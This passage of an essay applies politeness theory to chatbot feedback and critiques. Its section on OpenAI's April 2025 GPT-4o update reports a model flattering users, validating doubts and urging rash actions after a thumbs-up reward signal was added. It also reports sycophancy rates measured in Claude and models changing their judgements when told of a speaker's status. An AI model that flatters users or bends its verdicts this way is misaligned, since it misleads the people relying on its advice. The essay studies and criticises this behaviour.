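OpenAI writes its Model Spec mainly for people, whereas Anthropic writes *Claude's Constitution*, which describes Claude's intended character and values, mainly for Claude. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic sums up its aim as a model that is "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". It also wants Claude to avoid deceptive actions.

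Honesty is a reason to avoid false praise and care is a reason to be tactful, but aims this general don't determine how to word a particular criticism. Similarly, in the experiments on imaginary poems, people told to be both informative and kind followed that instruction in several different ways.

Anthropic's method of measuring sycophancy shows more specifically what the company wants. According to the company's description, which the blogger Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, an automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its positions when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly whatever the person wanted to hear. Proportionate praise rules out exaggerated approval, and frankness leaves little room for hints or silence. Reply A could meet all four criteria, since none requires harsh wording.

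### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy when the company released a very sycophantic version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on how well models follow their developers' rules, cites this release as an example of a model failing to follow them.

After OpenAI released the update to users on 24 and 25 April 2025, ChatGPT began to offer "uncritical praise for virtually any user idea", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Gentler or blunter wording alone would not have fixed the problem, because encouraging a rash plan changes the advice itself.

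The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback from users. According to its longer account, from 2 May, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals during training and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

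For example, suppose an honest review of the memo scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering review scores 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on thumbs | Honest review | Flattering review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The flattering review gets the higher total score once the weight on the main signal falls below about 57%, even though the honest review still scores higher on that signal. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and the company thought each change might have contributed.

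OpenAI's checks before the release failed to stop it. The standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users, which it later called "the wrong call". Users' approval was a poor safeguard because a flattering model is good at winning it.

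Afterwards, OpenAI started adding sycophancy tests to its release checks. It promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a release, even when users like the new version, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned to offer users an optional early trial, publish notes on small updates, and give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction in training.

### Choosing a tone

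OpenAI also promised users a choice of default personalities. By January 2026, according to ChatGPT's release notes, users could select a base style and tone and adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use. They could already write custom instructions, such as "be blunt about my drafts".

Someone who turns down a model's warmth setting is presumably asking for less positive politeness, such as compliments and enthusiasm. The model could still hedge and apologise a lot, so less warmth doesn't necessarily make it blunter. A user who wants plain verdicts may do better to ask for them directly.

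The default tone also changes for people who never open the menu. OpenAI announced at least five updates to the style of its faster "Instant" models between January and May 2026. The January update made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and the February one made it "more measured and grounded in tone". In March, the company reduced both caveats and "overly declarative phrasing" in GPT-5.3 Instant, which would mean less heavy hedging and less bald assertion. A study of ChatGPT's tone may therefore be out of date within weeks.

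If tone settings work as OpenAI intends, they should change a review's wording but not its verdict. OpenAI writes that a model's factual stance "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". One way to check is to submit the same memo under each setting and compare the grades and the faults listed. If a blunt setting lowers the grade from 6 to 4 but the list of faults stays the same, the verdict has probably changed. A longer list is harder to interpret, because the model may be judging more harshly or may be leaving less out.

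Written instructions can affect more than wording, as they did in Naveed and Fain's experiments. But those instructions covered how to judge a claim as well as how to speak, so we can't infer from the result what a setting that changed only style would do.

### How closely models follow the rules

Both companies acknowledge that their models fall short of these documents. Anthropic warns that Claude "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". OpenAI describes its Model Spec as partly a target, usually no more than three months ahead of how its models behave.

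In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) report how closely six OpenAI models follow the company's Model Spec. They tested the models on 596 short prompts covering 225 specific requirements. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant.

| Model | Compliant answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
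| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Newer models generally did better, but these figures cover everything from safety to formatting. With fewer than three prompts per requirement on average, the test gives only a rough idea of how well a model follows any single rule, such as the one on flattery. The older models were also tested on rules that OpenAI wrote after training them. GPT-5 Thinking got the highest score, but it was also the grader and might have favoured its own way of answering. The researchers checked the grading instructions against human labels, which reduces that risk.

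Anthropic's classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, according to the passage Willison quoted. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. Claude may flatter people more on these subjects, or the classifier may be less reliable at identifying proportionate praise for a spiritual belief than for a budget.

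A model can improve overall and still move away from a particular rule, as refusals show. OpenAI wants refusals never to be "preachy", and rejects even "Sorry, I won't engage with content like that" as possibly judgmental. Yet in Li, Wang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.3 called the request wrong when refusing far more often than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was the least compliant model in OpenAI's own test. OpenAI may still find some of those refusals acceptable. Its approved reply to a request for racist jokes gives a moral reason in a fairly neutral tone, explaining that the model doesn't write content that insults people for their race.

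## What the categories miss about the tone of a response

The refusal that OpenAI rejects as possibly judgmental begins with an apology, which a coder using Brown and Levinson's categories would count as negative politeness. Linguists have pointed out such gaps between wording and tone since the 1980s. Some of their objections are about particular languages, and others are about what politeness is. Chatbots raise another problem, because Brown and Levinson were describing speakers who care about their own face as well as other people's.

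### Face in Japanese, Chinese and Persian

Brown and Levinson thought that people everywhere have both positive and negative face. Matsumoto (1988) questioned this for Japanese in *Reexamination of the universality of face*. She argued that Japanese speakers care less about protecting private territory than about their position in a group and its acceptance of them. One of her examples is *yoroshiku onegaishimasu*, a set phrase for a first meeting that means roughly "please treat me well". It asks a stranger for a favour, which should threaten the stranger's negative face, but in Japan it is polite because it acknowledges that the speaker depends on the other person.

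Sachiko Ide argued in 1989 that much Japanese politeness isn't a strategy. Speakers have to choose a verb ending that suits the relationship even when a statement threatens nobody's face, such as "Today is Saturday." Yueguo Gu raised a related objection about Chinese in 1990. A Chinese host may repeat an invitation several times, and guests normally take this as warmth, not pressure. Haugh (2005) lists 15 critics or teams of critics, most of whom consider the concept of negative face biased towards an Anglo-American idea of politeness.

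Brown and Levinson had already allowed for some of this in their 1987 book. They held that the two wants are universal, but that cultures differ in what threatens them and in how much distance, power and rank count. A repeated invitation would then rank as a small imposition in China. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any custom will fit some choice of weights. It also doesn't answer Ide's point, since a verb ending that speakers need in every sentence can't be a response to a threat. Pizziconi, in *Re-examining politeness, face and the Japanese language*, argues that the Japanese critics encouraged too sharp a contrast between languages whose speakers choose strategies and those whose speakers follow social rules.

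Ide's objection matters when coding a chatbot's review in Japanese, because a bald criticism such as "The figures don't support the conclusion" can still end in a respectful verb form. The coder has to record both the bald criticism and the verb form, which an English translation doesn't show.

The clearest evidence that models can be polite in the wrong way comes from Persian. In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) tested models on taarof, an Iranian system of ritual politeness in which people decline offers they would like to accept and make offers they expect others to decline. When a taxi driver says "Be my guest this time", the passenger should insist on paying. They wrote 450 role-play scenarios with help from GPT-4, and 70% of them called for taarof. GPT-4 then judged whether each reply matched what Iranians would expect. The table shows how often people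 and models replied appropriately.

| Who replied | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 82% | 91% |
| Heritage speakers | 60% | 87% |
| Non-Iranians | 42% | 82% |
| Five models, prompted in English | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as the non-Iranians, although each human group had only 11 people. A politeness classifier rated 84.5% of the responses from Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Iranian expectations. A typical mistake was to accept an offer immediately, with warm thanks.

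This result counts against the classifier more than against Brown and Levinson. In their terms, refusing the driver's offer could be negative politeness, because it avoids imposing on him. But a coder couldn't predict from the categories that the driver expects a refusal. Taarof mostly concerns offers, requests and compliments, so the study also doesn't show how well models criticise someone's work in Persian.

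When the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3 rose from 37% to 69% on those that called for taarof, and GPT-4o improved by 33 percentage points. Although the English prompts mentioned Iran, they evidently didn't bring out everything the models had learned about taarof.

Asking a model to write in English as a native speaker of another language is a poor substitute for having it write in that language. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) gave 600 requests for personal advice to eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. For each of 12 languages, they compared the advice a model wrote in that language with the advice it wrote in English as a "native speaker" of it. One user complained that a boyfriend always answered feedback with "I didn't mean to". When GPT-5.5 wrote in Korean, it drafted a reply in which the user hoped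 he "won't hear my feedback as an attack". When it wrote in English as a Korean speaker, it drafted one in which the user warned him that "we're not solving anything" if he couldn't listen.

Across the languages, the "native speakers" used more words of warmth and belonging, but GPT-4o, the annotator, rated their advice as less attentive to other people's feelings. Counting friendly words would therefore have ranked the two versions in the opposite order. Won and Hu warn that their results describe models, not real speakers of these languages. Still, the results show that a researcher studying how a chatbot advises Korean users should ask it in Korean.

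### Indirect wording and the reader's judgement

Brown and Levinson rank hints as safer for face than any on-record strategy. In *Indirectness and politeness in requests* (1987), Shoshana Blum-Kulka tested whether people also find hints more polite. She asked Hebrew and English speakers to rate different ways of making a request. Both groups rated hints as the most indirect, but conventional questions such as "Could you move your car?" as the most polite. She suggested that a hint imposes on hearers by making them work out what the speaker wants.

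The finding challenges only Brown and Levinson's placing of hints above negative politeness, the category in which they already put "Could you move your car?" The same difficulty arose with POLLy, an early computer program based on their strategies. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in some cultural settings occasionally found the program's indirect sentences rude.

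A planner might be irritated by a hint like "Councillors usually ask what a new lane costs" and prefer the more direct "Could you add the cost?" The rates of indirect language in ELEPHANT and similar tests therefore shouldn't be treated as rates of politeness.

Other linguists doubt that any wording is polite in itself. Gino Eelen argued in 2001 that researchers had confused their technical notion of politeness with the judgements people make about one another. In *Modelling linguistic politeness (II)* (2003), Richard Watts distinguished behaviour that people expect and hardly notice, which he called politic, from behaviour that strikes them as polite. In *Politeness in Pragmatics* (2017), Kádár also locates politeness in the moments when people assess someone's behaviour. Brown's later review of the field, *Politeness and impoliteness*, describes a general shift towards studying how people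 negotiate politeness in context.

Watts's distinction fits chatbots well. The first time a chatbot opens a review with a compliment, the planner may find it kind. By the twentieth review, he probably expects the compliment and would notice only if it were missing. A coder would still label it positive politeness every time. Readers also react differently to tones within the same category, as they did to excited and obsequious chatbots in Rehani and colleagues' studies.

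Miriam Locher and Watts suggested in 2005 how researchers could keep the categories despite this objection. They argued that Brown and Levinson's theory is really about how speakers soften threats to face, and that the people involved decide whether the softening is polite. Grainger, who has analysed courtroom talk with an updated version of the theory, notes that some scholars still avoid it as ethnocentric and out of date. But Locher and Watts's distinction can still work for studying chatbots, with coders labelling the softening and readers rating the tone.

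### Rudeness and condescension

"The date is wrong" and "Only a fool would get the date wrong" are both bald on-record, because neither contains redress. Brown and Levinson wanted to explain how people soften threats to face, so they wrote little about how people make them worse. *Impoliteness* (Culpeper, 2013) discusses separate strategies for attacking face, including positive impoliteness, which attacks positive face, and negative impoliteness, which attacks negative face. Culpeper's original 1996 list also includes sarcasm and failing to be polite where people expect it, such as not thanking someone for a present.

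Condescension is particularly easy to mislabel. "Would you like me to explain what a comparison group is?" is an offer in the form of a question, so a coder might well record two kinds of politeness, even though a planner with a degree in statistics would probably feel insulted. Culpeper lists condescension under negative impoliteness, but a coder needs to know something about the planner to apply that label.

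Culpeper's account of impoliteness involves behaviour that people intend as offensive or that others presume is intended that way. A chatbot may have no intention of offending anyone, but its reader can still presume that it does, so the account can still be used to describe how readers interpret a response.

Coders can apply such labels consistently to clear examples. Mehta and colleagues sorted 1,500 user prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish into positive politeness, negative politeness, bald wording, and Culpeper's positive and negative impoliteness, with an average kappa of 0.83. But a language model had written each prompt to fit one of these five categories, which must have made the sorting easier. Coders would probably agree less about whether a chatbot's review was accidentally condescending.

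### Power and distance between a user and a model

In 1992, the psychologists Thomas Holtgraves and Joong-Nam Yang reported experiments that tested the weightiness formula by having Americans and South Koreans word requests. As Brown and Levinson had predicted, people were more polite when the hearer had more power, when the two were less close, and when the request was larger. But the three effects didn't simply add up, because when one factor was already high, the others tended to make less difference.

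Suppose a writer uses two softening phrases in a minor criticism of a colleague, four in a serious criticism of the same colleague, and four in a minor criticism of her boss. Seriousness and power each add two phrases, so simple addition predicts six for a serious criticism of the boss. Holtgraves and Yang's results suggest that she would use fewer, perhaps five.

Distance has been the least reliable of the three factors. When Roger Brown and Albert Gilman applied the formula to four of Shakespeare's tragedies in 1989, power and rank worked as predicted, but characters were more polite to people they liked. Brown and Levinson's *D* combines how well two people know each other with how much they like each other, which can affect politeness in opposite ways. Both studies also dealt largely with requests, so they are weaker evidence about criticism.

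*P* and *D* are harder to define for a chatbot. A planner can't fire it or delay its promotion. He can close the chat, cancel his subscription or press the thumbs-down button, but one person's rating has little effect. Users have real power only as a group, through their effect on training, as the GPT-4o update showed. The developer has more, since it trains the model and can write its standing instructions. Most of this power takes effect before the conversation begins and is much the same whoever the user is, so the formula gives a chatbot little reason to be more careful with a head of department than with an intern.

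Models do react to descriptions of status, however. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), two copies of a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, rated the sentiment of film reviews, saw each other's ratings and then reconsidered. The copy described as a junior trainee moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials, compared with 24% for the copy described as a senior expert and team leader. When Barkett gave the senior title to a weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the junior title to GPT-4.1 nano, the effect disappeared, and both models moved towards their partner's rating about 75% of the time.

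Barkett studied ratings rather than wording, and no users took part, but the result suggests a difficulty in applying Brown and Levinson's formula to models. They assume that power changes how a speaker expresses an opinion, but not the opinion itself. If a chatbot is told that the head of department wrote a memo, it may soften its criticism or change its assessment of the memo. Counting hedges alone would not distinguish these two effects.

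Brown and Levinson define social distance as the same in both directions, which makes sense for two colleagues. But a planner who has talked to a chatbot every evening for a year may feel close to it, while the chatbot may have no record of those conversations, or only a few stored notes.

The rank of the criticism carries over best, because it depends on how much the criticism matters to the hearer. A planner whose promotion depends on the memo has more to lose from criticism than one who wrote it as an exercise, whoever reviews it.

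### Whether a chatbot has face to lose

Human critics protect their own face as well as the reader's. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) argues that chatbots have no such face needs. On this account, users don't need politeness to get things done, because a chatbot won't stop cooperating when insulted, the way a person might.

Mehta and colleagues found that polite prompts improved the average quality of models' responses by up to 11% and that impolite ones lowered it. Courteous or direct prompts worked best in English, deferential ones in Hindi and assertive ones in Spanish. People often give worse answers to rude questions, and a model could have learned that pattern from human conversations, so a drop in quality after an insult doesn't show that the model took offence or has any face to protect.

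People sometimes act as though computers have face. In a 1999 experiment by Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney, people who had worked with a computer rated its performance more favourably when they answered questions on that computer than when they answered on paper or on another machine. *Towards a Sociolinguistics-Based Framework for the Study of Politeness in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) nevertheless suggests that face may be too strong a concept for how people deal with computers. *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024) accepts that this may be true of websites and applications, but considers face a better fit for social robots. Chatbots fall in between, since they have no body but can hold a long conversation. In any case, the planner has face, and a chatbot's comment can embarrass him even if nobody else sees it.

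The developer may also have something to lose. In *Forms of Talk* (1981), Goffman distinguished the animator, who produces the words, from the author, who composes them, and the principal, whose position they express. A colleague who criticises the memo is all three. A chatbot is the animator and author of its review, but the principal is less clear. A badly wrong review may embarrass the developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A manager who pastes the review into an email to the planner becomes the principal, and the review's hedges then protect the manager.

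Coders can use most of Brown and Levinson's categories without deciding whether a language model has intentions. "Might" weakens a verdict and a compliment expresses approval whether a person or a model wrote the sentence, and the reader's wants are real in either case. Off-record criticism is harder to code because it depends on what the speaker meant. *Examining Gender and Power on Wikipedia Through Face and Politeness* (2024) makes the broader argument that a threat to face comes from the speaker's intention and not from particular words. For a chatbot, a coder can replace the speaker's intention with what a sensible reader would infer, or with the verdict the model gives when asked plainly.

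Explaining the wording takes more than categorising it. Brown and Levinson explain a hedge by the speaker's calculations about face. They described an idealised speaker and didn't claim that people make these calculations consciously, so a chatbot wouldn't need to be conscious to fit their explanation. But its wording would have to depend in some way on the threat to face.

*Does a Chatbot have a Face?* found that ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Copilot all produced both face-threatening and face-saving acts. It attributes these to the human language the models were trained on rather than any concern for face. Training on users' preferences, or an instruction to sound warm, could lead to the same wording. Classifying "might" as negative politeness describes what the word does for the reader, but not which of these causes produced it.

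Researchers could narrow the possibilities by giving a model the same faulty memo with unusual combinations of rank, closeness and stakes, such as a stranger with great power over the model but nothing to lose from criticism. If the amount of redress rose and fell with the described threat even in these cases, stock phrases would be a poor explanation. The result would show that the model's wording depended on the factors Brown and Levinson thought mattered, though not that the model cared about anyone's face.

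### What sentence labels leave out

Even perfect labels would miss much of a review's tone. Each row below describes two reviews of the bus-lane memo that could have the same proportions of bald, softened and hinted criticism.

| Feature | One review | The other review |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Makes 10 comments | Makes 100 comments |
| Order | Starts with the missing comparison | Reaches it after nine remarks about commas |
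| Layout | Puts the faults in a paragraph | Lists them under a bold heading, "Major problems" |
| Repetition | Contains the planner's first compliment from the chatbot | Contains the same compliment as every earlier review |
| Sincerity | Praises a chart that the model also graded highly | Praises a chart that the model graded poorly |
| Truth | Corrects a wrong date | "Corrects" a date that was right |
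| Completeness | Mentions all five faults | Mentions only the two smallest |

Researchers can measure some of these features easily, for example by counting words or noting how far down the main criticism appears. Other research looks at the order of feedback. Zapata and colleagues compared model-written reviews with a sequence that earlier research had found in British instructors' comments: a general impression, a recap of the student's ideas, strengths, weaknesses, suggestions and an overall judgement. Reviews from an uncustomised GPT-3 had only some of these parts, while reviews from GPT-4, which could draw on past students' work and the instructors' own publications, had all of them.

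Zapata and colleagues based much of their analysis on appraisal theory, which the linguists James Martin and Peter White developed to study how people express opinions. The theory divides attitude into feelings ("this worried me"), judgements of people ("you were careless") and appreciation of things ("the evidence is thin"). Brown and Levinson would class both "you were careless" and "the evidence is thin" as bald on-record, but most planners would find the remark about themselves harsher. Appraisal theory also covers engagement (how much room a writer leaves for other views) and graduation (how strongly the writer puts the point).

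The GPT-3 reviews were categorical, with comments such as "The writer fails to provide a clear argument". The customised GPT-4 used more graded criticism, calling one student's critique "somewhat limited". The GPT-3 reviews also tended to refer to "the text" or "the essay", and mostly used "the writer" in criticisms and suggestions. A tactful critic would usually do the reverse, attributing strengths to the person and faults to the text. A coder who labelled only the criticisms would miss how the praise was worded. But Zapata and colleagues analysed just six reviews from each system, and the systems differed in both the model and the material available to it, so either could have caused the difference in tone.

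Appraisal theory avoids one difficulty with hedges, because a coder can record that "might" leaves room for another view without deciding whether the reviewer was tactful or unsure. But the label doesn't show why the reviewer hedged. The distinctions between kinds of opinion are also not always easy to apply, as Imamovic and colleagues found with similar ones.

Helen Spencer-Oatey's rapport management framework, which she developed from about 2000, covers face, but also what people think they are entitled to and what they want from an exchange. Suppose the planner has ten minutes before a deadline and asks a chatbot to check his spelling. It replies with 2,000 considerate words about his statistics. He may not find any of the sentences offensive, but the reply ignores both his request and his deadline. Spencer-Oatey's framework also covers the choice and order of topics, which coding by sentence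 misses. To use it, a researcher has to find out what the planner expected, probably by asking him.

None of these frameworks can establish whether a criticism is correct. A chatbot might ask a planner, "I may be missing something, but didn't accidents start falling before the lane opened?" when the planner's figures show that they didn't. A coder would record this as a considerate question, but the planner could spend an afternoon looking for a mistake he hadn't made.
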